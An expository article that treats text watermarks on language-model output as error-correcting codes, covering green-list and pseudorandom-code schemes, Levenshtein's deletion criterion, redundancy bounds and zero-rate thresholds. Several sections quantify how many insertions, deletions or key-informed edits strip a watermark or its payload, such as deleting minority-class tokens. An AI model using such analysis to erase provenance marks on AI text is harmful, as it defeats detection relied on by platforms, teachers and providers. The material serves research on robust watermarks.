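# How many insertions and deletions a text watermark can survive: limits from coding theory

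## What does it mean to treat a text watermark as a code?

A text watermark is a statistical signal in the wording of a text that readers do not notice but a program with the right key can find. Its main use today is to mark the output of large language models so that a platform, a teacher or the model's provider can recognize the text later. Some watermarks show only that a marked model wrote the text. Others also carry a message, called the payload, such as the ID number of the user who requested the text. Cutting, adding or replacing words damages the signal in both kinds.

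Coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages through noise, has long dealt with this kind of damage. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a corrupted copy. Most of the theory concerns substitutions, where one symbol is replaced by another. Insertions and deletions have proved much harder to handle, although Vladimir Levenshtein began the study of them in 1966 (Haeupler and Shahrasbi, 2021, *Synchronization Strings and Codes for Insertions and Deletions*). To apply the limits from this work to watermarks, we need to match each part of a watermarking scheme to a part of a code, starting with how a model picks its words.

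### How a key steers the choice of tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a vocabulary of typically 50,000 or more. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token, which then affects the probabilities for the one after it. Current watermarking methods embed a signal by intervening in this draw while the text is being generated, whereas older methods altered a finished text. Qiu, Fang and Chang (2026) stress this difference in *ClockMark*.

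*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known scheme. Before the model draws each token, the program computes a hash (a scrambled number) of the preceding token and uses it to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. If the preceding token is "the", the split might put "river" and "old" on the green list and "stream" and "ancient" on the red list. In the strict version, the model can pick only green tokens. In the softer version, the program adds a constant to every green token's logit. This makes green tokens more likely to be picked when several words would fit, but has little effect when one word is nearly certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack".

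Detection needs no access to the model. Anyone who knows the hash function and the random number generator can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If the lists are of equal size, an ordinary writer hits green about half the time, so a text of *T* tokens with *G* green ones gets the score

z = 2(G − T/2) / √T.

Ordinary text has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of exceeding z = 4, and sixteen green tokens in a row are enough to reach it.

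Other schemes leave the model's token distribution unchanged. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example with two tokens. At each step, the key supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the model emits the first token if the number is at most that token's probability, and the second otherwise. Each token keeps its probability on average over keys, but someone with the key can still check whether the text follows the numbers.

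### From word lists to codewords

The green-list scheme sends the same symbol, "green", at every position. If the favoured class changes from one position to the next, the sequence of classes can carry a message. *CORE-BREW* (2026) does this in the simplest way, using a key to split the vocabulary once into two classes, 0 and 1. An error-correcting code turns each piece of the payload into a string of bits, the codeword, and at each step the next bit determines which class the model should favour. A decoder with the key looks up the class of every token and reads back a string of 0s and 1s. A scheme can also use more than two classes. *RMCW* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the vocabulary into *q* bins with a keyed hash and raises the logits of the bin that the codeword specifies.

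| Coding theory | Text watermark |
|---|---|
| Key | The secret that provider and detector share; it fixes which tokens stand for which symbol |
| Alphabet, of size q | The classes of token that the scheme distinguishes |
| Codeword | The sequence of n target symbols, one for each token |
| Payload | The k message bits, such as a user or model identifier |
| Rate | k / (n log₂ q), the payload as a share of the most that n symbols could carry |
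| Channel | Whatever alters the symbols between the codeword and the detector |
| Decoder | The program that turns tokens back into symbols and looks for a codeword |

For a binary code, where *q* is 2, the rate is the number of payload bits per symbol. *ArcMark* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) counts bits per token in the same way, and tests payloads of one to four bytes in texts of 300 tokens. A payload of three bytes, or 24 bits, can distinguish almost 17 million users, and over 300 tokens its rate is 0.08 bits per token. Most of the codeword is therefore redundancy, which helps the payload survive errors.

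Some of those errors occur before any editor touches the text. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) gives a general method that replaces the random numbers used to sample tokens with codewords. Each symbol of the text is then correlated with the matching symbol of the codeword, but not always equal to it. When the next token is nearly certain, the codeword cannot change it. The token's entropy, which is its unpredictability measured in bits, limits how much a watermark can hide there. The channel therefore consists of the model's departures from the codeword followed by the editor's changes, and a code has to tolerate both.

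### Detecting a mark and reading a message

A zero-bit watermark has only one possible message, "present", and its detector answers yes or no. A multi-bit watermark has a payload to read, which is harder than detecting a watermark. Wang and colleagues observe that a detector only needs to find some structure that unmarked text is unlikely to contain, and fragments of a codeword may provide it even when the full codeword can't be recovered. Reading is also judged more strictly. Gilani and colleagues measure the share of messages recovered without any errors rather than the share of correct bits, because one wrong bit in an identifier can point to another user.

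A detector that flags every text would survive any amount of editing, so every claim of robustness needs a matching claim about unmarked text. Golowich and Moitra (2025), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, state this formally as soundness. For any text fixed before the key is drawn, the probability that the detector reports a watermark must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any inverse power of the security parameter, a number that sets the strength of the cryptography. Experimenters commonly fix the false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that a detector flags, at 1% and report how many marked texts the detector still catches.

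To control the false positive rate, Kuditipudi and colleagues measure how well the text fits the true key, repeat the measurement with many freshly drawn keys, and report roughly the fraction of those keys that fit at least as well. A detector for multi-bit marks can also return the wrong message. According to *CertMark* (2026), earlier multi-bit schemes return whichever message scores highest, with no bound on the probability that it is wrong.

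### Insertions, deletions and lost synchronization

A substitution replaces one symbol with another. A deletion removes a symbol and closes the gap, and an insertion adds a symbol and shifts the later ones along. A deletion and an insertion at the same place can produce any substitution, so a code that withstands insertions and deletions also withstands substitutions.

The difference shows in a codeword of ten binary symbols. One editor substitutes the second symbol and another deletes it:

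| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the substitution | 0 | **0** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the deletion | 0 | **0** | **1** | **0** | **1** | 1 | **0** | **1** | **0** | – |

A decoder that compares position by position finds one error after the substitution. After the deletion, it finds seven errors in the eight symbols that follow the gap, though all eight are intact. This count is higher than usual because the codeword alternates often. With a random binary codeword, about half of the shifted symbols would match by chance, but unmarked text matches just as often, so the decoder would still get no information from them.

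Insertions and deletions make the decoder lose synchronization, meaning it no longer knows which received symbol belongs to which original position. A visible gap would do far less harm. Con and Li (2025), in *Oblivious Deletion Codes*, take the word 1001011 and remove its second and fifth symbols. If blanks mark the missing symbols, the receiver sees 1?01?11 and knows which positions to fill. Without blanks, it sees only 10111. Theorists have known for some 70 years that the best achievable rate is 1 − *d* when symbols go blank at random with probability *d*. Nobody had found the exact best rate for symbols deleted at random with the same probability when Cheraghchi and Ribeiro (2019) surveyed the field in *An Overview of Capacity Results for Synchronization Channels*.

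Ordinary editing easily produces such shifts. Replacing a word with a synonym is a substitution at the word level, but if the old word was one token and the new one is two, the edit also inserts a token.

Deletions harm some watermarks more than others. A green list that depends only on the preceding token is back in alignment right after a deletion. Using one list for the whole text, a variant that *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) covers, requires no alignment at all. Wang and colleagues compared detectors on 500-token texts at a 1% false positive rate. Random deletion lowered the detection rate for green-list marks only from 99.7% to 98.2%, but lowered it from 95.0% to 55.2% for marks from a pseudorandom code, a keyed code whose codewords look like random strings. The comparison covers only one implementation of each, but the difference is in the direction we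 would expect from the loss of alignment. The green-list scheme is resilient because it follows the same rule everywhere, but for the same reason its signal carries no message by itself.

To say how much editing a code survives, theorists use edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one string into another. Two conventions are in circulation. Golowich and Moitra count a substitution as one edit. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, allow only insertions and deletions, so a substitution costs two, and this gives a convenient formula:

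distance(x, y) = |x| + |y| − 2 · LCS(x, y).

Here |x| is the length of x, and LCS(x, y) is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest string that deletions alone can produce from both. In the ten-symbol example this length is 9 in both cases, so the deletion gives 10 + 9 − 18 = 1 and the substitution gives 10 + 10 − 18 = 2. An "insdel error" is one insertion or one deletion, as in the second convention. The choice of convention matters when comparing results, because edits to 10% of the tokens under the first may count as insdel errors equal to 20% of the tokens.

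### Three kinds of editor

How much damage a given number of edits does depends heavily on who places them. The mildest editor deletes or alters each token independently with a fixed probability. People don't edit prose this way, but the model is tractable and makes a fair first test.

The standard adversary in coding theory is at the other extreme and knows both the code and the codeword he is attacking. In *Coding against deletions in oblivious and online models*, Guruswami and Li (2016) allow him to delete a given fraction of the symbols, choosing the positions that do the most damage. He succeeds if two codewords have a long enough subsequence in common. For a watermark, this adversary is an editor who holds the key. This could arise in practice, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues allow for a provider who publishes the detection algorithm so that others can run it.

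The third editor is also an adversary, but he has no key. He can place his edits as cleverly as he likes, but he doesn't know which tokens stand for which symbols. Definitions differ on whether his edits can depend on the text. In the oblivious model of Guruswami and Li, he picks the positions without seeing the codeword. Golowich and Moitra let his edits depend on the text, as long as he chose his method without the key. Their model is closer to a student reworking an essay, since the student can read it.

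Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate how much knowing the key helps an editor weaken the watermark. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, all green, and the editor changes 200 of them. If he knows the key, he can turn each changed token and its successor red, which leaves 600 green tokens and a score of about 6.3. If he doesn't, each of those 400 tokens has only an even chance of turning red, so about 800 tokens stay green and the score is about 19. Both texts remain detectable because their scores are above the threshold of 4.

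Researchers want watermarks to survive edits to a constant fraction of the text, not just a fixed number of edits, since longer texts can easily receive more of them. Golowich and Moitra argue that replacing 5% of the words with synonyms takes little effort at any length, and even an honest copy-editor makes changes at a roughly steady rate.

A watermark can fail because an editor has made more changes than any code of its rate could survive. It can also fail after far fewer changes, either because the text was too predictable to hold the codeword or because the scheme's decoder tolerates fewer changes than the theory permits. Which of these limits do the watermarks now in use reach first?

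## When do insertions and deletions make two codewords indistinguishable?

If an editor's insertions and deletions could have turned either of two codewords into the received string, no decoder can determine which payload the text carried. The number of changes needed depends on the two most similar codewords. This section assumes that the editor has the key.

Levenshtein (1965) gave a simple test for whether insertions and deletions can make two codewords indistinguishable, in *Binary codes capable of correcting deletions, insertions, and reversals*. The paper first appeared in Russian, and later work usually cites the 1966 English translation.

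### Levenshtein's criterion

A code whose codewords all have length n corrects every combination of up to t insertions and deletions exactly when the longest common subsequence (LCS) of every two distinct codewords is shorter than n − t.

For one half of the proof, suppose two codewords x and y have a common subsequence of length n − t. If the editor deletes the other t symbols from either codeword, the decoder receives the same string in both cases.

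For the other half, suppose that some string z can arise from x by *a* deletions and *b* insertions, and from y by *c* deletions and *d* insertions, with neither total above t. At most *b* + *d* symbols of z are insertions in one account or the other. All the remaining symbols come from both codewords, in the same order, so they form a common subsequence. The length of z is n − *a* + *b* if we count from x and n − *c* + *d* if we count from y. Subtracting *b* + *d* from each gives

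LCS(x, y) ≥ n − *a* − *d* and LCS(x, y) ≥ n − *c* − *b*.

The four numbers add up to at most 2t, so *a* + *d* and *b* + *c* cannot both exceed t. At least one of the two inequalities therefore gives an LCS of length at least n − t. If every pair of distinct codewords has an LCS shorter than n − t, no such z exists, and the decoder can always identify the right codeword.

The first half of the proof used only deletions, but insertions alone would also work. Inserting the leftover symbols of x, then those of y, into each gap of the common subsequence gives a string of length n + t that contains both codewords as subsequences, so t insertions can produce it from either one. For example, 1001 and 0011 have the common subsequence 001. One deletion turns both of them into 001, and one insertion turns both into 10011. Alon, Bourla and colleagues (2022) note in *Logarithmically larger deletion codes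 of all distances* that the lengths of the longest common subsequence and the shortest string containing both words always add up to |x| + |y|.

A code that survives t deletions therefore also survives t insertions, or any mixture with the same total. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Code with correction of deletions and insertions*, adapted from an article by Levenshtein, states the condition in terms of distance, requiring any two codewords to be more than 2t insertions and deletions apart. This is the same test, since the distance between two words of length n is 2n − 2 · LCS.

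An editor who can only delete words is therefore as dangerous to a watermark as one who can also insert them, if both make the same number of changes. But this equivalence does not extend to algorithms. Guruswami, He and Li (2021) point out in *The zero-rate threshold for adversarial bit-deletions is less than 1/2* that a fast method for correcting deletions does not automatically handle insertions.

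### A code that corrects one deletion

The four words 0000, 1001, 0110 and 1111 form a code that survives any single deletion:

| Codeword | Sum of the positions that hold a 1 | Possible results of one deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 000 |
| 1001 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 001, 101, 100 |
| 0110 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 110, 010, 011 |
| 1111 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 111 |

Each of the eight three-bit strings appears exactly once in the last column, so the decoder can always trace a string back to its codeword. A fifth codeword cannot be added, because any string it could turn into already comes from another codeword. The word 1001 has three possible results rather than four, because deleting either zero gives 101. In general, one deletion can produce as many different strings as the word has runs, which are unbroken blocks of the same symbol.

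The criterion implies that the code also survives one insertion. An insertion can turn each codeword into six different five-bit strings, and the four sets of strings do not overlap. Together they contain 24 of the 32 five-bit strings.

The middle column shows how to build such codes at any length. A code of length n contains only the words for which the sum of each bit times its position leaves a chosen remainder when divided by n + 1. In the example, n + 1 is 5 and the remainder is 0. According to *Tutorial on algebraic deletion correction codes* (2019), Varshamov and Tenengolts proposed these codes in 1965 for a channel that can turn a 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1. Levenshtein noticed that they also correct a deletion, and *On Single-Deletion-Correcting Codes* credits him with the decoding method.

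The method works because the drop in the checksum identifies the missing symbol. After a deletion, each 1 to the right of the gap moves one place left and lowers the sum by 1. Let w be the number of 1s in the received string.

- If the missing symbol is a 0, the sum falls by the number of 1s to its right, which is at most w.
- If the missing symbol is a 1, the sum also falls by that symbol's own position. The total loss is then w + 1 plus the number of 0s to its left, which is always more than w.

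The loss is at most n, so the remainder on division by n + 1 determines it. The decoder compares the loss with w to find which symbol is missing, then puts it back in the right place.

Suppose the decoder for the four-word code receives 101. The sum is 1 + 3 = 4, so the loss is 1. This is no greater than w, which is 2, so the missing symbol is a 0 with one 1 to its right, and the codeword was 1001. If the decoder receives 001 instead, the sum is 3, the loss is 2 and w is 1. The loss is greater than w, so the missing symbol is a 1 with 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 zeros to its left, and the codeword was also 1001. If the editor removed one of two equal neighbours, the decoder cannot determine which one, but the codeword is the same either way.

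This protection requires little redundancy, meaning n minus the number of payload bits. *List Decoding of Insertions and Deletions* (2017) explains that the n + 1 possible remainders divide all 2ⁿ binary words into n + 1 codes, and that the code with remainder 0 is the largest, with at least 2ⁿ/(n + 1) words. Its redundancy is therefore at most log₂(n + 1), or about 10 bits in a codeword of 1,000 bits. As n grows, no code can provide the same protection with much less redundancy.

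For a long time, nobody found a way to extend the checksum to two deletions with as little redundancy. Helberg and Ferreira generalized it to several deletions, but their codes need redundancy proportional to n even for two, according to *Making Every Edit Count* (Gabrys, Singhvi and Yaakobi, 2026). Linear codes, which are standard in ordinary error correction, don't solve the problem either, because a linear code that corrects even one deletion has a rate of at most 1/2.

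### The price of t deletions

Levenshtein used two counting arguments to find upper and lower bounds on the size of the largest binary code that can correct any fixed number t of deletions. The lower bound comes from showing that a code of a certain size must exist.

When n is large, a binary code of length n that corrects t deletions has room for about 2ⁿ · t!/nᵗ codewords. A typical binary word of length n has about n/2 runs, and t deletions can turn it into roughly (n/2)ᵗ/t! different strings of length n − t. Words with far fewer runs are too rare to matter. No string can be reachable from two codewords, and only 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings of length n − t exist, so dividing 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ by (n/2)ᵗ/t! gives the limit.

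The existence proof uses a greedy procedure that picks any word as a codeword, crosses out every word the decoder could confuse with it, and repeats with the words that remain. Each confusable word can be reached from the codeword by deleting t symbols and then inserting t symbols. Each step has at most about nᵗ/t! possible results, so each pick crosses out at most about (nᵗ/t!)² words. The procedure therefore yields at least about 2ⁿ/(nᵗ/t!)² codewords.

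Expressed as redundancy, the two results are

log₂(nᵗ/t!) ≲ redundancy of the best code ≲ 2 log₂(nᵗ/t!).

For n = 1,000 and t = 10, the two ends are roughly 78 and 156 bits of redundancy. The asymptotic formula becomes accurate as n grows while t stays fixed, so at this length it is only a guide. Every 1,000-bit word has the same number of possible results after ten insertions, and packing these results instead gives a firm minimum of 68 bits. The greedy procedure, counted exactly, still needs no more than 156. The best binary code of length 1,000 can therefore carry between 844 and 932 payload bits through any ten insertions and deletions.

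### Sixty years of narrowing the gap

For fixed t and large n, the lower bound on redundancy is about t log₂ n bits and the upper bound is about 2t log₂ n bits. There is no such gap for substitutions, because classical BCH codes correct t of them with about t log₂ n bits of redundancy.

Alon and colleagues made the first asymptotic improvement for deletions. They drew a graph with a vertex for every word and an edge between any two confusable words, so that a code is a set of vertices with no edges among them. This graph contains few triangles, and a known theorem guarantees larger edge-free sets in such graphs than the greedy procedure finds. The number of codewords grows by a factor of order log n, which saves about three bits of redundancy at n = 1,000, give or take a constant.

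En Gad (2026), in *Polynomially larger deletion codes by linear hashing of substring counts*, was the first to reduce the leading term itself, from 2t log₂ n to (2t − 1) log₂ n for every fixed t of at least 2. The proof gives each word a label computed from its short substrings and keeps words that share a label. It uses about n times fewer labels than a greedy-type argument would need, so some confusable words share a label. En Gad shows that these conflicts form no odd-length cycles once a limited share of the words is removed. The remaining words can then be split into two groups with no conflicts within either, using one extra bit. For two deletions, the leading coefficient falls from 4 to 3, while the lower bound stays at 2. This saves about ten bits at n = 1,000, but the smaller terms could easily outweigh the saving at that length. Whether 2t − 1 is the best possible coefficient is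 an open question.

These are proofs that codes exist. The greedy procedure would have to search through all 2ⁿ words, and En Gad gives no efficient way to construct the new codes. Until recently, the best codes with practical-looking algorithms needed about twice the greedy redundancy for three or more deletions. Three groups removed that penalty in the autumn of 2026:

- Bui, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Seed Recycling*, append a short hash that separates the message from every word it could be confused with. Earlier schemes paid once for the hash value and again for the seed, the number that selects the hash function. Many seeds work equally well, so the encoder can let its choice among them carry message bits, and the seed becomes almost free.
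- Xie and Chen (2026), in *Explicit Edit Codes via Multicoloring*, apply a similar idea to alphabets of every fixed size, which would suit watermarks that sort tokens into more than two classes.
- Gabrys and colleagues fix one hash function for the whole code and encode messages directly into words that have the same hash value and no confusable partner among them. Their redundancy for binary codes is at most 2t log₂ n plus a constant that depends on t.

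All three count a substitution as one error, so their codes also survive t replaced symbols, which would otherwise count as t deletions and t insertions. This helps a watermark because replacing a word is a common edit. The algorithms are efficient only in theory, though. Bui and colleagues prove a running time that grows as n²ᵗ⁺² log² n, which is more than 10⁶⁶ operations for n = 1,000 and t = 10.

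### When edits are a fixed share of the text

Longer texts receive more edits, so for watermarks t should grow with n. Let p be the number of insertions and deletions as a fraction of n. If p is small, the errors are on average 1/p symbols apart, and it takes about log₂(1/p) bits to specify where an error lies within a stretch of that length. Locating all pn errors therefore takes about pn log₂(1/p) bits, or p log₂(1/p) per symbol.

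A code needs roughly this much redundancy, because a decoder that recovers the codeword can also work out a set of edits that explains the received string. *Deterministic Document Exchange Protocols, and Almost Optimal Binary Codes for Edit Errors* (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2018) gives the best possible rate of a binary code as 1 − Θ(p log(1/p)), where Θ means that the loss is of this order, up to a constant factor. The order is the same if the only errors are substitutions. At small p, losing synchronization therefore changes the constant and makes good codes much harder to construct, but it does not make the necessary redundancy grow faster.

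For long binary codes, the two counting arguments bound the redundancy in terms of the binary entropy function H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)). The greedy procedure needs at most 2H(p) redundant bits per symbol, and packing by insertions shows that at least (1 + p) · H(p/(1 + p)) − p are necessary.

| Insertions and deletions, as a share of n | Redundancy per symbol that every code needs | Redundancy per symbol that is enough | Best rate lies between |
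|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.84 and 0.93 |
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.43 and 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.06 and 0.62 |

The range is narrow at 1% and very wide at 10%. An editor who replaces 5% of the tokens is already in the last row, because each replacement counts as one deletion and one insertion.

Cheng and colleagues, and independently Haeupler (2018) in *Optimal Document Exchange and New Codes for Insertions and Deletions*, constructed binary codes with rate 1 − O(p log²(1/p)). Their rate loss exceeds the optimum by at most a factor of order log(1/p), whereas the loss in the best earlier constructions shrank only about as fast as √p. Encoding and decoding take polynomial time, even when the number of errors grows with n.

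Both constructions start from document exchange, a problem in file synchronization. A sender has a file, a receiver has an edited copy, and the sender transmits a short summary that lets the receiver restore the original. The sender cuts the file into blocks and computes a hash of each. The receiver searches the copy at every offset for stretches with the same hashes, which finds the unedited blocks even if they have shifted. The two then halve the blocks and repeat to narrow down where the edits are.

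If there are k edits, only on the order of k blocks can be wrong at each level. The hashes stay in a fixed order, so an ordinary code for substitutions can correct the ones that the receiver gets wrong. Each level needs on the order of k log(n/k) bits and there are about log(n/k) levels, so the summary needs on the order of k log²(n/k) bits in total. To turn the scheme into an error-correcting code, the encoder appends the summary to the message and separately protects the summary against edits.

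Haeupler also found a randomized summary whose length is within a constant factor of the optimal k log(n/k) bits. It works only if the edits do not depend on the random bits used in the hashes, which suggests that a secret key can help a code. Cheng and colleagues have a second construction with redundancy of order k log n. This is optimal when k grows more slowly than n, for example like √n, but the construction is useless when k is a constant fraction of n.

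These guarantees apply to very small p and contain unspecified constants that matter at the lengths and error rates of ordinary text. At p = 1%, the expression p log₂²(1/p) is already 0.44, so a constant above 2.3 would reduce the guaranteed rate to zero. At 5%, the expression is 0.93. The theorems therefore give no guarantee for a 300-token text with one word in twenty replaced.

The greedy procedure does apply at that length. The three-byte identifier from the earlier example has 24 bits spread over 300 binary symbols. An exact greedy count shows that some code with 2²⁴ codewords survives any 30 insertions and deletions, which is 10% of the length or the equivalent of 15 replaced tokens. The model's own departures from the codeword would count toward these 30 errors, leaving fewer for an editor's changes. The count proves only that such a code exists, since finding it by the greedy method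 would mean searching through 2³⁰⁰ words.

Counting arguments cannot determine how many errors are too many. The greedy procedure guarantees a positive rate only while p is below about 11%, but codes may still exist above that. The packing argument is too weak to rule out a code that carries 24 bits in 300 symbols and survives even 150 deletions. Finding the zero-rate threshold, the fraction of errors above which no positive rate is possible, requires examining how long a common subsequence two binary words must have.

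## What fraction of edits leaves no room for a payload?

Below the zero-rate threshold, a text twice as long can carry twice the payload, but above it the payload becomes an ever smaller fraction of the text's length and may stop growing altogether. This section assumes that the editor knows the whole code and that the decoder must never return a wrong message. As before, p is the number of insertions and deletions divided by the text length n, so replacing a token counts as two errors. By Levenshtein's criterion, a code survives pn errors exactly when no two codewords have a common subsequence of length (1 − p)n or more, so it is enough to study deletions.

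### The majority argument

In any binary string of length n, either 0 or 1 fills at least half of the positions, so among any three such strings, two must share a majority bit. If that bit is 0, both contain at least n/2 zeros, and n/2 deletions can reduce either one to the same string of zeros. A code that survives n/2 deletions can therefore have at most two codewords, however large n is.

The editor attacks a watermark with two classes of token by deleting the tokens of the rarer class, and some of the others if necessary, until n/2 tokens of a single class remain. The decoder then learns only one bit, which class was more common. Few readers would accept the resulting text, so an editor who cares about the prose would stop well short of this ceiling, which is a limit on what codes can survive.

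A one-bit payload can survive far more errors. The length-n codewords 00…0 and 11…1 share no symbols, so a decoder can tell them apart as long as there are fewer than n errors.

The argument extends to any alphabet. Among q + 1 strings over q symbols, two must share their most frequent symbol, which appears at least n/q times in each. Deleting a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols therefore leaves at most log₂ q bits of payload. *An improved bound on the fraction of correctable deletions* (Bukh, Guruswami and Håstad, 2016) points out that this limit holds even if blanks mark where symbols were deleted, so lost synchronization does not cause it.

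The majority-bit argument also settles a case that the packing argument could not. When the 24-bit identifier is carried in 300 binary symbols, an editor can use 139 deletions to reduce the first 278 symbols to 139 copies of one bit. The last 22 symbols stay unchanged, so the decoder can receive at most 2 · 2²² = 2²³ different strings, which is too few for 2²⁴ identifiers. No code can therefore carry this payload through 139 deletions (46% of the length), while the greedy procedure guarantees a code that survives 30.

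### What random codes achieve

A natural way to look for good codes is to pick the codewords at random. Two random binary strings of length n have a longest common subsequence of about γn, where γ is the Chvátal–Sankoff constant, whose exact value is unknown. Bukh and colleagues cite bounds of 0.788 and 0.8263, so the fraction of deleted bits that random codes can survive is at least 17% and at most about 21%. The literature usually rounds the upper figure up to 22%. *A Public-Key-Dependent Adversarial-Deletion Ceiling for Fixed-Alphabet Multi-Bit Pseudorandom Codes* (2026) uses a sharper lower bound of 0.7927 for γ, which reduces the upper figure to 20.7%.

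Random codes do badly because a common subsequence can skip symbols in either string whenever the next ones don't match. Two unrelated strings can therefore share a subsequence about four-fifths of their length, although they match at only half of their positions.

The weakness carries over to pseudorandom codes, whose codewords have to look random. In the public-key version, anyone can create codewords with a public key, but decoding them requires a secret key. *A Public-Key-Dependent Adversarial-Deletion Ceiling* proves that no binary public-key pseudorandom code with a multi-bit payload reliably survives the deletion of more than 20.7% of its bits if the editor can use the public key and the decoder returns a single message. This limit exists because a computer can quickly find the longest common subsequence of two strings. If it were much shorter for two codewords than for two random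 strings, the codewords would not look random.

### Codes that survive 41% of deletions

To do better, a code needs a regular structure that random strings lack. Bukh and colleagues construct positive-rate binary codes that survive any fraction of deletions below √2 − 1, or about 41.4%.

The construction has two layers. The outer code uses a large alphabet, and any two of its codewords have only a short common subsequence. The inner code replaces each letter with a long binary word that alternates between 0 and 1 at a speed unique to that letter. One letter might become 0101010101…, another 0000111100001111…, and a third would have even longer runs.

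Suppose a common subsequence pairs part of the fast word with part of the slow one. To match a run of zeros in the slow word, it has to skip every second symbol of the fast word, so each match uses up one symbol of the slow word and two of the fast word. Two codewords of length N have 2N symbols between them. At three symbols per match, their common subsequence can have a length of at most about 2N/3, so the code survives the deletion of up to about a third of its symbols. Two copies of the same letter match without any skipping, but the outer code ensures that this seldom happens. A more complicated set of inner words raises the number of symbols used per match from 3 to 2 + √2, or about 3.41. The longest common subsequence then has a length of at most about 2N/3.41, which is 58.6% of N, so the code survives the deletion of up to about 41.4% of its symbols.

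For larger alphabets of q symbols, the same method produces codes that can correct a fraction of deletions approaching 1 − 2/(q + √q). Random codes reach only about 1 − 2/√q when q is large. With an alphabet of 10,000 symbols, the structured codes can tolerate the deletion of about 99.98% of a codeword, compared with about 98% for random codes.

Bukh and colleagues also give a decoder that runs in nearly linear time, but the codewords are far too long for any text. The simpler version is guaranteed to come within four percentage points of its limit of one third only if the outer codewords share at most 1% of their symbols in order. By the majority argument, this requires an alphabet of at least 100 letters. Run lengths at least triple from one letter to the next, so the slowest inner word has runs of more than 10⁴⁷ symbols. The rate is positive, as the definition of the threshold requires,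 but too small for the result to be of direct use for a document of a few hundred tokens.

### Why no code reaches one half

After the codes of 2016, no one knew whether better ones could survive any fraction of deletions below one half. Earlier work had shown only that codes must fail at 1/2 minus a margin that shrinks to zero as the codewords grow. Guruswami and colleagues proved that the margin stays above a positive constant δ₀. In any binary code with more than 2^((log N)^A) codewords of length N, where A is a constant, two codewords have a common subsequence longer than (1/2 + δ₀)N. A code that survives a fraction 1/2 − δ₀ of deletions can therefore carry at most (log N)^A bits, so its rate goes to zero as N grows.

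The proof starts by finding two codewords that resemble each other. It cuts every codeword into pieces and records, for each piece, how many 1s it contains and how it oscillates between stretches rich in 0s and stretches rich in 1s. There are fewer possible records than codewords, so two codewords must have the same one. If their bits are evenly balanced, matching the 1s of one codeword with the 1s of the other gives a common subsequence of length N/2. The proof then gains a little more in one of three ways:

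- **Imbalance.** If both codewords contain clearly more of one bit than the other, matching the more common bit already gives more than N/2. The same trick works on long pieces that are unbalanced in the same direction.
- **The Green strategy.** Balanced codewords can still contain patches with more 0s than 1s, say twelve 0s and ten 1s. If such patches of one particular size are common in both codewords, a small shift makes many of them coincide. Switching from 1s to 0s inside these patches gives twelve matches instead of ten.
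- **The Blue-Yellow strategy.** Some strings oscillate at many scales, with too few patches of any one size for the Green strategy to work. The proof then pairs a patch that consists almost entirely of 0s (Blue) with an ordinary patch from the other codeword (Yellow).

An example with round numbers shows how the third strategy finds more pairs. A Blue patch has 1,000 zeros and 10 ones, and the Yellow patch opposite has 1,000 zeros and 1,111 ones. Matching the zeros gives 1,000 pairs but moves the match much further along one codeword than the other. Elsewhere the codewords swap roles, so matching the zeros there evens out the difference. After both steps, the match has passed 1,121 ones in each codeword and contains 2,000 pairs. Matching the ones instead would have given 1,121 pairs. The actual proof requires more than a million zeros for every one in a Blue patch, and much of it is devoted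 to showing that the codewords swap roles often enough.

Guruswami and colleagues show that δ₀ is at least 10⁻⁴⁰, but did not try to optimize this bound. They guess that the true threshold is near the lower end of the range, perhaps exactly √2 − 1, because current construction methods seem to stop there. They also conjecture that a code beyond their limit has at most on the order of log N codewords. No work from 2022 to 2026 appears to have improved either end of the range, so the threshold for binary codes lies between 41.4% and very slightly under 50%.

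### How much rate is left below the threshold

For every alphabet size, a code that survives pn deletions has rate at most 1 − p, a limit called the Singleton bound. If the editor deletes the last pn symbols of each codeword, the remaining strings must still all be different, and there are only q^((1 − p)n) strings of that length.

For a fixed alphabet, the editor can combine truncation with the majority argument. He picks a prefix of length qpn/(q − 1) and deletes all of it except for a 1/q share, made up of copies of its most frequent symbol. This takes exactly pn deletions and leaves at most log₂ q bits of information in the prefix. The rest of the codeword has to carry almost the entire payload, so for long codewords

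rate ≤ 1 − qp/(q − 1).

This is the Plotkin bound, which coding theorists first proved for substitutions. It falls to zero at p = 1 − 1/q. For binary codes it equals 1 − 2p, which is 0.6 at 20% of errors. The packing argument gives a stricter limit of 0.42 at that error rate, and the Plotkin bound is stricter only above about 40%.

### Restoring positions with synchronization strings

Codes can easily reach the Singleton bound for substitutions and blanks if the alphabet is large enough. To reach it for insertions and deletions, a code must also recover the symbols' lost positions while barely reducing its rate.

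The obvious remedy is to number the symbols. If each symbol carries its position, a deletion leaves a missing number, which the decoder treats as a blank. An insertion produces a duplicate number, and the decoder can blank out that position. Planting a wrong symbol takes two edits, deleting the right one and inserting another with the same number. If a blank counts as one unit of damage and a wrong symbol as two, k insertions and deletions cause at most k units. But the numbers take up log₂ n bits per symbol, so the rate goes to zero as n grows if the rest of the symbol has a fixed size.

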